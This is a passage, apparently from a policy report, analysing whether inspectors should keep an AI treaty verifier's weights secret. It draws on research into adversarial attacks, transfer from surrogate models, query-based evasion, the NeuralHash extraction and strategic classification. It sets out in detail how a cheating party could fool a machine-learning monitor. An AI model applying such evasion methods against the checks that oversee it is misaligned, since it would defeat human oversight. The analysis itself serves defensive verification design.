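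*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) describes the difference that access to the weights makes in terms of who moves first. When the attacker has the weights, the defender commits to a model and the attacker responds to it. When the attacker can neither see nor query the model, both sides choose without knowing the other's choice, and the attacker has to practise on a surrogate model and hope the attack also works on the real one.

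### When cheating pays

A state that cheats, instead of simply leaving the treaty, wants to keep the treaty's benefits, so it has to stay undetected. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary. Let d be the probability that inspections expose the violation, B what the host gains if they don't, and C what it loses if they do. Honest behaviour counts as zero. Cheating pays only if

(1 − d)B > dC,

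which means that the chance of escaping, 1 − d, has to exceed C/(B + C). With B = 1 and C = 10, the host needs an evasion probability above 10/11, or 90.9 per cent, to risk a single check. If five checks land on violating records and the verifier errs independently on each, all five have to go the host's way. It then needs the fifth root of 10/11, or 98.1 per cent, on every check.

| Loss if caught (gain = 1) | Evasion needed, 1 check | Per check, 5 checks | Per check, 100 checks |
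|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 87.1% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 98.1% | 99.90% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.80% | 99.99% |

All the figures in this part are calculated from the inequality, not taken from a source. Nobody knows what B and C would be for a real state. Also, only checks that land on a violating record count. If 1 per cent of records are violations and the inspector samples 300 records, about three checks will land on a violation, and the host needs each violating record to have a 96.8 per cent chance of passing.

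With C = 10, a 9.1 per cent chance of detection, d, is enough to make the host expect to lose by cheating. A verifier that misses nine violations in ten would therefore still deter cheating, provided the host can't tell which ones it will miss. A host with a copy can find out by testing records on it. The verifier is as accurate as before, but it adds nothing to d for any record that the host has tested and found to pass.

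The five-check figure is also too favourable to the inspector, because it assumes independent errors. Suppose the host has no copy and believes a disguise has a 92 per cent chance of working on the verifier. If the checks were independent, the host's chance of passing all five would be 0.92^5, or 66 per cent, and it would stay honest. But all five checks use the same model. If the disguise works on every record or on none, the chance of passing all five is still 92 per cent, which is above the 90.9 per cent threshold, so the host cheats. With a copy, the host could test the disguise first and remove the remaining 8 per cent of doubt.

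The loss C depends on whether the host can explain away an accusation. If it can pass off four in five "not compliant" verdicts as malfunctions, forfeiting only its gain, its expected loss drops from 10 to 2 and the evasion probability it needs drops to 66.7 per cent. Here, the host's having a copy helps the inspector slightly, because a host that could have tested the record in advance is less credible when it blames a malfunction.

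The verifier is unlikely to be the only thing that could expose a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, including sensors that measure a data centre's power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. If everything apart from the verifier had a combined 10 per cent chance of exposing the violation, d could not fall below 0.1 whatever the host did with its copy, and at C = 10 the host still could not expect to gain by cheating. It would be unwise to count on that 10 per cent, because Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of the layers that depend on people unclear and expect a determined state to be able to get around the technical ones until research makes substantial progress.

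### How well defended models hold up

How often a search with the weights succeeds depends on the model, and most measurements are of image classifiers. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the builder attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answer for each altered image. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores the resulting models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks run by a tester who has the model's weights. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) summarised the leaderboard in July 2026. The best model on each of three image sets scored as follows.

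| Image set | Largest change to any colour value | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255, about 3% of the range | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255, under 2% of the range | 78.80% | 62.12% |

By my calculation, image changes too small for most people to notice turn about a fifth of the best model's correct answers into wrong ones on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and two fifths on CIFAR-100. The 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 list do much worse on average, with 53.44 per cent accuracy under attack.

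The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere, but progress was already slow by then. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a then-record 73.71 per cent on CIFAR-10, achieved with 500 million training images. The current best is less than two points higher.

The success rate of one in five is an average over images that the testers did not choose for their weakness, so a host that picks its records could do better. If the attack worked on one violating record in five, independently, a host with 20 candidates would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one it could disguise, and it would know which. It could then reach the 90.9 per cent it needs by limiting its violation to the records it had disguised, if those were enough for its purpose.

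Making a model more robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel puts the most robust ImageNet model 12.2 points below the best ordinary one. In a verifier, a loss like that would mean more false alarms or more missed violations, even if the host is honest.

A robustness score holds only for the kind of change that the test allowed, and a treaty host need not keep its changes small. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) removed the limit on the size of changes for four robust ImageNet models, which had scored between 42.2 and 62.3 per cent under AutoAttack. They used a search program to guide an image generator towards pictures that one model confidently placed in one category and a second model confidently placed in another. Sixty people then sorted 1,008 of these pictures, choosing between the two categories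 each time. Each model matched individual people's choices about half the time (48.6 to 51.3 per cent), whereas the majority view of the other participants matched those choices 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time.

The figure of one half follows partly from the experiment's design, because when two models disagree over two categories, a person can agree with only one of them. The experiment does show that none of the four models agreed with people clearly more often than the rest. Seventeen other robust models give a fairer measure, because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time.

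The search used the models' output probabilities, not their weights. But a single run could need up to 11,000 trial pictures, which a host could test in private only with a copy of the verifier.

### From images to records

The closest evidence for a verifier, which reads text and tables, comes from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). Howe, McKenzie and colleagues turned language models of 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters into classifiers, for instance to sort spam from ordinary email. They attacked the classifiers by adding a short string to each text, and in one of the tests they had full use of the weights. They calculated the success rate using only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

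Larger models resisted the attack better on some tasks but not on others. When the task was to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20 per cent of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. In spam detection, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to defeat.

The attacker's computing budget had a steadier effect. Attacks succeeded more often as the attacker used more computation, even after adversarial training. At every model size tested, if both sides doubled their computation, the attacker gained more than the defender. This advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that large enough adversarially trained models might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend.

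The largest models now in use have far more than 14 billion parameters, so that point may be closer than it was, but the study doesn't show whether anyone has reached it. A state that wanted to get a few valuable records past a verifier could also spend much more on each record than any academic attacker.

The image results could make the host's task look either easier or harder than it is. An image attacker can shift every pixel by an invisible amount, whereas a text attacker must change a word or a digit at a time, which leaves fewer ways to change the verdict without changing the meaning. But the image benchmarks forbid large changes, and a host can rewrite an entire record. The 62 and 75 per cent figures therefore can't serve as estimates for a treaty verifier, but they show that a decade of work on a simpler problem has not produced a model that reliably resists attack by someone who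 has its weights.

### What limits the host

A treaty host has less freedom than an attacker in a benchmark test, who can submit any input within the permitted limits. The host has to submit a record of something that happened, and the rest of the inspection system restricts what the host can do to that record.

The hashes fix every record in advance, so the host has to rehearse against the verifier it expects. If the two states later reread old records with a newer verifier, or choose the verifier only after the records are fixed, the host will have rehearsed against the wrong one.

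Recomputation limits what the host can invent. If the host claims that a certain dataset produced a certain model, the sealed room can rerun part of the training and compare the results. A harmless dataset made up for the inspectors would not reproduce the model, so the host has to disguise the data it really used while keeping it good enough to train on. Baker and colleagues include partial reruns in their scheme, but they list detecting deliberately deceptive code and data as an unsolved problem.

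The need to keep a record usable can severely limit how a host alters it. Malware developers face a similar limit. *Phantomware* (2026), a paper on detecting new malware, points out that an altered program must still do its harmful work, which leaves a "discrete and highly constrained search space". It also presents a formal argument that no method of altering programs can guarantee success, because for some programs and detectors, the detector may catch every working variant. The argument shows that an attacker can fail, but not how often. A host with a copy of the verifier would also discover such a failure in private and lose only the time spent trying.

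The host is similarly limited in how it can alter tabular records. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for models that read tabular data, requires altered records to preserve the relations between fields. In a data centre's log, for example, the energy used has to fit the number of chips and the hours they ran. A host that changes one entry to pass the verifier's check may have to change several others, and some of those may be in records the taps have already hashed.

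Because the inspector samples records at random, disguising one record well is not enough. If the violation involves 10,000 records, the inspector might ask for any of them. A host with a copy of the verifier can test all 10,000 in advance, and the extra work is mostly computing. The inspector could make this harder by having the verifier read several randomly chosen records together, since the host can't test every combination. The host could still test a few thousand random combinations to estimate its chances of avoiding detection. Reading records together also brings back the danger that the inspector will hide a password in its choice of sample, so the two states would have to decide which risk concerns them more.

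### Errors that need no copy

Some violations may get past a verifier without any rehearsal. In a test published in September 2026, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, asked language models to judge files of evidence about computer networks. Each file, or dossier, was supposed to prove that a change to a network's settings had taken effect. The researchers started with six sound dossiers and made four altered versions of each, with one visible defect apiece:

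- a snapshot that was out of date
- output attributed to a command that nobody had declared
- an observation that a later one contradicted
- a summary presented as raw output from a device

Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, read every dossier three times with no indication of which were altered. Both accepted all six sound dossiers and all 24 altered ones. A simple program with fixed rules for the four defects accepted all the sound dossiers and rejected all the altered ones.

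The comparison favors the program because the researchers wrote its rules for the four kinds of defect they planted, and it would have missed a fifth. The models were also small, the dossiers all came from six network tasks, and nobody had tuned the defects to deceive anyone. That last limitation makes the result more worrying for an inspector, because the defects got through without any effort to find the models' weak points. For errors like these, p(closed) is already close to one, so keeping the weights from the host would not protect against them.

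Reading a dossier again with the same model added nothing, because each model gave the same answer all three times on every dossier. Using a second model didn't help either, as both made the same 24 mistakes.

In another part of the study, the researchers made 27 dossiers by taking satisfactory evidence and giving it the wrong source, swapping one record for another, or keeping it after the network had changed. A method that judged only the content accepted all 27, while fixed checks on where each record came from and when it was collected rejected them all. Two states could publish checks like these with little risk, because knowing that a record must match its hash and come from the right cable does not help the host to forge one. But the checks depend on honest collection. Zhang and colleagues assume that the devices supplying the evidence report accurately, and in a treaty the taps would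 have to ensure this.

Fixed rules could therefore cover whatever can be stated exactly, such as dates, sources and totals, and leave the AI verifier only the questions of judgement. Zhang and colleagues found no measurable benefit from their language-model verifiers, and they say that a proper test would need unfamiliar evidence whose meaning is in doubt. A treaty verifier would have to judge that kind of evidence.

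## How much protection comes from withholding the weights

If the inspector withholds the weights, the host can still practise attacks on its own model, learn from past verdicts or steal the weights. In tests on images, the best attacks developed on another model caused undefended classifiers to get wrong between three fifths and nearly all of the images they had classified correctly, depending on the image set. For defended classifiers, the share was at most about a fifth. Learning from verdicts looks too slow and risky for a cheating state. Theft is the biggest weakness, because the verifier has to run on the host's territory.

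### Practising on another model

Fenaux and colleagues measured how often altered images that mislead one classifier also mislead another. They collected 181 classifiers, some with defences such as adversarial training, and used 18 as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. They used nine attack methods to alter images to mislead a surrogate, within RobustBench's limits on the size of a change, and then tested the altered images on the targets. The attacker had no access to the targets' weights or outputs.

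The table gives the percentage of images that the targets got wrong. The two middle columns are averages over the nine attacks, and the last gives the figure for the most successful pairing of attack and surrogate.

| Targets | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Median defended surrogate | Best pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0 | 77.4 | 26.8 | 98.4 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3 | 14.8 | 21.3 | 29.5 |
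| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2 | 57.4 | 32.4 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3 | 30.0 | 32.6 | 36.5 |

Keeping the weights secret did very little to protect the undefended CIFAR-10 models. A host that stands to lose ten times as much as it could gain by cheating needs a 90.9 per cent chance of passing before cheating is worthwhile. If a treaty verifier failed as often as these models did under the best attack, that host would cheat even without seeing the weights.

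Attacks on defended models worked better when the attacker's surrogate also had defences. On CIFAR-10, an undefended surrogate raised the targets' error rate by an average of 2.5 percentage points, and the median defended surrogate raised it by 9.0. It therefore helps the host to know how the inspector built the verifier, a point that Fenaux and colleagues analyse as a game. The host would probably have this knowledge, because two states that agreed to use a verifier would have discussed how to build it. If the inspector had fine-tuned a public model, the host could practise on that model.

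The host wouldn't need to match the inspector's skill, either. Fenaux and colleagues found no consistent link between a defended surrogate's robustness and how well attacks transferred from it.

Having the weights seems to roughly double an attacker's success against defended CIFAR-10 models. The best transfer attack raised their error rate from 12.3 to 29.5 per cent, so it spoiled about a fifth of the answers that would otherwise have been right. When the attacker has the weights, the defended models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list get 46.6 per cent of images wrong on average, which corresponds to about two fifths. (Both fractions are calculated from published averages. The two groups of models overlap but are not the same, so the comparison is rough.)

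Those averages understate how much secrecy helps the inspector. A host with the weights knows which altered records will pass and can submit only those. With only a surrogate, it might expect one in five to pass, but it doesn't know which, and those odds are far below the 90.9 per cent it needs. It could improve them by using only records that mislead several different surrogates, though the published results don't show by how much.

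The figures also come from small changes to pictures, and on CIFAR-10 any of nine wrong categories counted as a success, whereas a violating record has to get one particular wrong answer from the verifier. Surrogates in such tests usually learn from the same public images as the target, and a host might not have the inspector's examples of violations. But the host has its own records and knows far better than the inspector what a violation in them would look like.

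### A defence that depends on secrecy

If the inspector is confident that the weights will stay secret, it can train the verifier specifically against attacks developed on surrogates. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) tried this with image classifiers in *PubDef*. They assumed an attacker who can download any public model and practise on it, but can't train a model or send the target a long series of test images. They trained their own model on images that misled three or four public models, depending on the image set.

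The tests of PubDef used 264 attacks, made by combining 24 public models with 11 attack methods. Most of these attacks were not used in training. Under the strongest, the PubDef model for ImageNet kept about 62 per cent accuracy, against 36 per cent for the best adversarially trained model of the same architecture. On ordinary images its accuracy was 78.6 per cent, against 63.0 for the adversarially trained model, and less than two points below that of a model with no defence. Combining four public models into one surrogate didn't help the attacker on CIFAR-10, where PubDef still scored 91.7 per cent.

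Adversarial training has large drawbacks because it prepares a model for an attacker who has the weights. PubDef avoids most of these drawbacks by not defending against such an attacker, who can reduce its accuracy to zero. Publishing the weights of a verifier built this way would be about as harmful as possible.

Later work suggests that surrogates are more dangerous than they looked in 2023. Fenaux and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks used only undefended surrogates and so understated the errors that transfer attacks add to defended models, by a factor of up to 3.73. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to PubDef's own test, because half of its 24 public models were robust. But PubDef assumes that the attacker can't train a model, which is a poor assumption for a treaty, where the attacker may be a state that runs large data centres. Sitawarin and colleagues say themselves that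 a dedicated and well-financed attacker could probably train a private surrogate and might get past the defence.

### Learning from the verdicts

A host could also learn from inspections by altering a violating record, waiting for the verdict and adjusting the next one. People who attack online services do this with automated queries. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports the median number of queries such attacks need against a standard ImageNet classifier that returns only its answer. The medians range from 328 to 9,731, depending on the attack. The original attack of this kind needed more than 100,000.

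They argue for counting the queries that get flagged rather than the total. A social media site may let a user upload a thousand holiday photos but suspend the account over one photo that its filter flags. In the attacks they studied, the classifier flagged about half of the queries or more, including 244 of the 328 in the attack that needed the fewest queries. They then redesigned the attacks to get fewer queries flagged. The best new version still had between 103 and 181 flagged on three tasks, and it needed two to three times as many queries in total.

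Under a treaty, each of those alarms would be a "not compliant" verdict on a real violation. If the two states stop after the third such verdict and call in people, the host gets three alarms instead of 103.

The host would also have to wait a long time between experiments. There is no established figure for how many verdicts a treaty would produce, so suppose the inspector samples 300 records a month and gets a verdict on each, or 3,600 a year. If 1 per cent of the host's records are trial violations, about 36 of them come up for judgement each year, and 328 queries take nine years. If each trial has to build on the results of the previous month's round, they take 27 years. (These are illustrative calculations, not published estimates.)

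The verifier could give far more verdicts than that, because running a model takes little compute. If it read a million records a year, the same 1 per cent would give the host 10,000 trials, more than even the least efficient attack needs. The small number of verdicts is therefore weak protection. The host's risk of being accused is stronger protection, and that risk grows with the number of checks.

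A host can probe the verifier with little risk by submitting records that are legal but look suspicious. If the verdict is "not compliant", the host can show the record to a human arbiter to prove that it was a false alarm. The host still learns something about which records the verifier flags. The inspector could watch for a host with an unusual number of near-violations, but a state with a large biology programme might produce many of them through honest work.

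The verdicts would also make poor training data for a surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues mention that an attacker can have the target model label examples and then train on the labels. But a host that appears to comply will see almost nothing except "compliant". If we assume that one verdict in a thousand is a false alarm, the standard entropy formula gives about 41 bits of information about the verifier from 3,600 verdicts. The host would do better to write its own examples from the text of the treaty and label them itself.

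Any output more detailed than a verdict would help the host much more. Sitawarin and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 model with a method that uses the classifier's confidence scores. The model's accuracy fell from 96.1 to 55.2 per cent after 100 queries per image, and to 8.8 per cent after 1,000. When they added random noise to the inputs, accuracy after 1,000 queries was 79.8 per cent, but the noise lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 88.9 per cent.

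This conflicts with one of the measures against leaks. Showing the verifier's explanations only to the host keeps the host's secrets from the inspector, but it also lets the host learn why the verifier flagged a violating record. The two states would probably have to limit how much the explanations contain, or keep them sealed until someone disputes a verdict.

Trials before the treaty takes effect also give the host a chance to probe the verifier. A host without the weights can't run its records through the verifier privately, so it will want a joint test to see how many false alarms to expect. A convincing test could take a million records. If the host writes them and sees each result, it can make a million queries without risking an accusation. The inspector could limit what the host learns by reporting only the total number of false alarms, or by having both states choose the test records.

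Attackers can sometimes evade a scanner that they can't inspect and can query only a limited number of times. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a paper on scanning people's phones for illegal material, cites experiments in which researchers did this to image-matching systems. Such systems compare fingerprints of pictures, and an alteration that defeats one of them is likely to defeat many others. The researchers therefore needed far fewer queries to the system they were attacking.

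### Theft from the sealed room

Fenaux and colleagues call attacks that use the model's weights unrealistic against most real-world systems, because companies usually guard their weights closely. But a company keeps its weights in its own building, while the inspector would have to send them into the host's building, where the host controls the walls, the power supply and the guards. A model with 14 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 28 gigabytes and fits on a memory card. The host needs to copy it only once, and the inspector might never find out.

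In 2021, somebody extracted a scanner from Apple's devices. That August, the company announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. A neural network called NeuralHash would turn each photo into a 96-bit fingerprint, which the phone would compare with an encrypted database. Unlike the cryptographic hashes that would fix a host's records, this fingerprint should stay the same when somebody resizes or compresses the photo.

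On 18 August, a pseudonymous programmer published what they described as a working copy of NeuralHash. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), which collects press reports from that day, adds that within hours someone else claimed to have found two different images with the same fingerprint. According to the programmer's announcement, which iHorseHead reposted in *AppleNeuralHash2ONNX*, the code was already in a version of the iPhone's software under obfuscated names. AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3* reports that Apple replied that this version of NeuralHash was not current and that it would not use it.

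In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) confirmed that the network could be extracted from a Mac by doing it themselves. They then used it to alter all 10,000 of their test images so that the fingerprints changed, usually with edits that people would hardly notice. They also gave about 91 per cent of the images a fingerprint from a list they chose. They expect such attacks to remain possible in any system that scans on the user's device, because the user always has the model.

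Some of the results didn't depend on extracting the network. Flipping a photo from left to right, which anyone can do and undo, changed 29 per cent of the bits in its fingerprint on average. A user who knew nothing about the network could have evaded the scanner that way.

The precedent is only a partial match for a treaty. Apple put the network on ordinary consumer devices and didn't rely on keeping it secret. Its *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (2021) invited researchers to inspect the code on the device. The company also insisted that NeuralHash was not a machine-learning classifier, because it recognised copies of known images rather than judging new ones. Weights would be much harder to extract from tamper-proof equipment in a sealed room than from a phone. But a hobbyist and a few academics were able to extract NeuralHash, and a treaty verifier would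 have to withstand a state's intelligence service.

Apple did keep some safeguards against false accusations out of users' reach. The blog Educated Guesswork lists a secret database of fingerprints, a second fingerprinting method on Apple's servers and a review by people. But the servers could decrypt only photos that had already matched, so they would never have examined a photo altered to avoid a match. Schneier on Security's *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) criticizes Apple for attending to the cryptography while seeming not to have considered how adversaries would treat the system as a whole.

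Unlike Apple, a treaty inspector can't run a second check on its own servers without taking the host's secrets home. Recovering the machine is also hard, because the host won't let a computer that has read its records leave the country. If the machine stays behind, the host can take it apart at leisure. Both sides might accept a machine that loses its memory whenever somebody switches it off, as in the design by Shumailov and colleagues, because that would erase both the records and the weights. But each side would have to trust the erasure, and the host would want to examine the machine beforehand for hidden transmitters, which would give it a chance to steal the weights.

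### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long distrusted this kind of secrecy. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy captures it. The modern version of this principle is that only the key should need to stay secret. By this standard, an inspector should build a verifier that works even if the host has a copy of it.

The weights make a bad cipher key, although the inspector could argue that they serve as one. An attacker can sometimes mislead the verifier by using a model that only resembles it, whereas a cipher key with a single error is useless. Someone who loses a key can quickly pick another at random, but a new verifier needs training and testing, and may share the old one's weaknesses. The inspector also has to bring the weights into the opponent's building to use them, which isn't true of a cipher key.

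A treaty doesn't need the kind of security that a cipher does. Someone trying to break a cipher can test every guess in private at no risk. A host without the weights can learn whether a guess works only at a real inspection, where a wrong guess exposes the violation. Secrecy that leaves a one-in-ten chance of getting caught would be far too weak by a cryptographer's standards, but it would be enough to deter a host with ten times as much to lose as to gain. Fenaux and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about classifiers. Obscurity is generally considered insufficient on its own, but it still helped the defender in their tests.

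This reply works only while the host doesn't have the weights, and the inspector can't simply average over the possibility that it does. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the host has stolen the file, and that its evasion probability is 95 per cent with it and 20 per cent without. The average is 42.5 per cent, which looks safely below 90.9. But the host knows whether the theft succeeded. If it did, the host cheats, and if it didn't, the host stays honest, so the inspector faces a 30 per cent chance of a violation that it will probably miss. (The numbers are invented to show the reasoning.)

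The sensible course is probably to follow both schools, by building a verifier that can survive publication and then not publishing it, but this sacrifices some accuracy if the weights stay secret. On CIFAR-10, under attack from public surrogates, PubDef kept 88.6 per cent accuracy and the best adversarially trained model of the same design kept 68.8. If the attacker has the weights, PubDef drops to zero, while defended models on RobustBench average about 53 per cent. On those figures, PubDef gives the better average result only if the chance of theft is below about 27 per cent, though this rough calculation mixes results from different models. Since a thief would know that it had succeeded, an inspector should probably require a much lower chance of theft than that before relying on secrecy, and few inspectors could be sure of this for a machine in a rival's building.

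## When secrecy helps a classifier and when it hurts it

An inspector that builds a verifier to work even when its weights are public, but keeps them secret, may do worse than one that publishes them. The attack experiments can't show this because they include no honest hosts. Under a treaty, honest hosts also prepare their records with the verifier in mind. To avoid a false alarm, a host might document where a dataset came from or explain an odd file name. If it doesn't know what the verifier looks for, it may do too little of this and be flagged even though it has complied.

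Researchers study such cases under the name strategic classification. Their usual example is a bank that commits to a classifier, f, which approves or refuses loan applicants based on features such as their credit history. Applicants who would be refused can change their features at a cost, for instance by opening another credit card, which doesn't make them more likely to repay. In the standard model, approval is worth 1 and refusal −1, so an applicant will accept a cost of up to 2 to turn a refusal into an approval. Each applicant makes the lowest-cost change that would get them approved, or none if that cost exceeds 2. The bank's error is the share of applicants it judges wrongly after these changes. A bank that expects them can set a stricter standard for approval from the start.

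### Two thresholds

Suppose each record has a score from 0 to 1 for how compliant it looks, and the scores are spread evenly over that range. Records that truly comply start at 0.5 or above. The host can raise any score by at most 0.2, and it raises a score only as far as it thinks necessary. (This example is invented, and its results are simple arithmetic.)

A naive verifier passes every record that scores at least 0.5. If the inspector publishes this threshold, the host raises the scores of violating records that start between 0.3 and 0.5, and they pass. The verifier then misjudges 20 per cent of all records. If the inspector hides the threshold and the host guesses 0.45, the host raises those scores only to 0.45, and the records fail. The compliant records pass without help, so the verifier makes no errors.

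A hardened verifier has a threshold of 0.7. If the inspector publishes it, the host can raise every compliant record to 0.7 but cannot raise any violating record that far, so there are again no errors. If the inspector hides the threshold and the host guesses 0.65, the host raises records only to 0.65, and every compliant record that started below 0.7 fails. These false alarms make up 20 per cent of all records.

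| Threshold | Published | Hidden, guess 0.05 too low | Hidden, guess 0.05 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (0.5) | 20% missed violations | No errors | 15% missed violations |
| Hardened (0.7) | No errors | 20% false alarms | 5% false alarms |

Secrecy therefore helps a verifier designed without gaming in mind, but it can hurt one designed to account for gaming. The effect is much larger when the host guesses too low. A host that guesses slightly too high does some unnecessary work but gets most of the same records through.

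### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, measure the effect of secrecy by comparing two error rates. They write f̂ for the applicants' estimate of the classifier, and err(f, f̂) for the bank's error when it uses f but the applicants respond to f̂. The price of opacity is

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

When the host guesses 0.05 too low, the effect of secrecy on errors is +0.20 for the hardened threshold and −0.20 for the naive one, where a positive value means that secrecy causes extra errors.

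A small mistake about the rule can change many verdicts. With the hardened threshold, the true rule and the host's guess disagree only about scores between 0.65 and 0.7, which is where 5 per cent of records start. But the host moves many other records to 0.65, so secrecy changes the verdict on 20 per cent. Ghalme and colleagues call this larger group the enlargement set, E. If Δ_f(x) is the point to which an applicant starting at x moves in response to f, then

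E = {x : f(Δ_f(x)) ≠ f(Δ_f̂(x))}.

Their main theorem shows that secrecy must increase the classifier's error if the probability of E is more than twice err(f, f), the error when published. In part of E, the classifier is right when published and wrong when secret, and in the rest the reverse is true. The increase in error is the probability of the first part minus that of the second. The published classifier gets every case in the second part wrong, so that part's probability is at most err(f, f), and the first part's is at least P(E) − err(f, f). The increase is therefore at least P(E) − 2err(f, f).

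The hardened threshold meets the condition, since E covers 20 per cent of records and the published error is zero. The naive threshold fails it, because E's 20 per cent is less than twice the published error, which is also 20 per cent. For the naive threshold, the theorem therefore does not determine the sign of the price, which is negative in this example.

Ghalme and colleagues also tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. They simulated how applicants would change six features, such as available credit and use of bank cards. They used Prosper's own risk grade as the correct answer for each request, not whether the loan was repaid. When the simulated applicants knew the rule, a classifier hardened against gaming was roughly 84 per cent accurate, about the same as an ordinary classifier when nobody games it.

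The researchers then made each applicant infer the rule from a sample of other applicants' results. The hardened classifier's accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points with small samples, and by about 4 points even with 4,096 examples per applicant. With 1,024 examples, most applicants who changed their features moved in the right direction, but many stopped short of the boundary.

In another of their simulations, which drew applicants from two overlapping bell curves, the price was negative however many examples the applicants saw. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of the field, likewise describes the price as positive under some conditions and negative under others. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) proves, for one model of how applicants respond to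 past classifiers, that secrecy can also backfire over many rounds.

Ghalme and colleagues explain that secrecy does harm because a bank that hides its classifier from applicants doesn't know how they will respond. If it could predict their mistakes, it could train for them. An inspector that knew the host would guess too low could use the 0.5 threshold in secret and make no errors. But if the host guessed too high, the inspector would still miss three quarters of the violations it would have missed under publication.

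### Publishing part of the rule

An inspector can also publish partial information about its classifier. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that applicants start with beliefs about which classifier the bank uses. The bank may then publish a list of possible classifiers, which must include the real one. Applicants rule out any classifier not on the list, then choose what to change about themselves by weighing the chance of approval against the cost of the change.

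One of their examples has two applicants, an unqualified one at 0 and a qualified one at 0.4. Both think there is a 20 per cent chance that the threshold is 0.1, a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.5 and a 70 per cent chance that it is 0.7. The true threshold is 0.5. An applicant gains 1 from approval and loses an amount equal to the distance moved.

If the bank publishes its threshold of 0.5, the unqualified applicant moves there and passes. If the bank publishes nothing, that applicant moves to 0.7 to be safe and also passes. But if the bank truthfully announces that the threshold is either 0.1 or 0.5, the unqualified applicant sees a two-thirds chance of passing at 0.1. Reaching 0.1 takes so little effort that moving to 0.5 no longer seems worthwhile, so the applicant stops at 0.1 and fails. The qualified applicant is already close to 0.5, moves there and passes, so the bank makes no errors.

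This would probably not fool a treaty host. A host with ten times as much to lose as to gain needs a 90.9 per cent chance of passing, so it would move to 0.5, where it is certain to pass. The announcement has only made the disguise easier for this host, which would otherwise have had to reach 0.7.

Such a host behaves more like the applicants in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), who change their features only if they can satisfy every classifier on the published list. Adding a classifier to the list can make this harder but never easier. In the threshold example, the inspector could announce that the threshold is between 0.5 and 0.7 and secretly set it at 0.5. A host that wants to be certain of passing has to reach 0.7, which no violating record can do. An honest host might raise some records unnecessarily, but all its compliant records pass even if it does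 nothing.

The inspector would get the same result by publishing a threshold of 0.7, provided that an honest host prepared its records properly. The range is more lenient towards an honest host that prepares badly, but it works only if the real threshold stays secret. If a cheating host learned that the threshold was 0.5, it could again get 20 per cent of all records wrongly passed.

Hikri and Rosenfeld report that hiding only a threshold has a limited effect. Lists of classifiers that weigh the features differently can do more. Three simple rules together can separate good applicants from bad ones more finely than any single rule of the same kind, so accuracy can be even higher than if no applicant had changed anything. But a longer list also makes it harder for qualified applicants to be sure of passing. An unrestricted rule-maker could publish a classifier and its exact opposite, and nobody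 could satisfy both, so the paper includes a regulator who limits the list. Two states in a treaty would have to negotiate such limits themselves.

Choosing the best list is also difficult. Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, even when the classifiers are plain thresholds. They give an efficient method for cases where applicants consider all the listed thresholds equally likely, but an inspector would rarely know what a host believes, including whether its beliefs meet that condition.

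### The cost of disclosing one fact

The loan studies include honest applicants, whom publication can help. In Fenaux and colleagues' study, the attacker and defender have directly opposed interests, so disclosure can only help the attacker or make no difference. The defender chooses between an ordinary image classifier and one with defences, and the attacker chooses which kind to practise on. The attacker's payoff is the percentage of altered images that the defender's model misclassifies. The average payoffs on ImageNet for one attack, VNI-FGSM, were as follows.

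| Attacker practises on | Defender uses an undefended model | Defender uses a defended model |
|---|---|---|
| An undefended model | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| A defended model | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender keeps its choice secret, the stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. In this game, both sides have to randomise. The defender uses the undefended model 21.53 per cent of the time, which makes the attacker's two options equally good, and the attacker's average payoff is 36.07 per cent.

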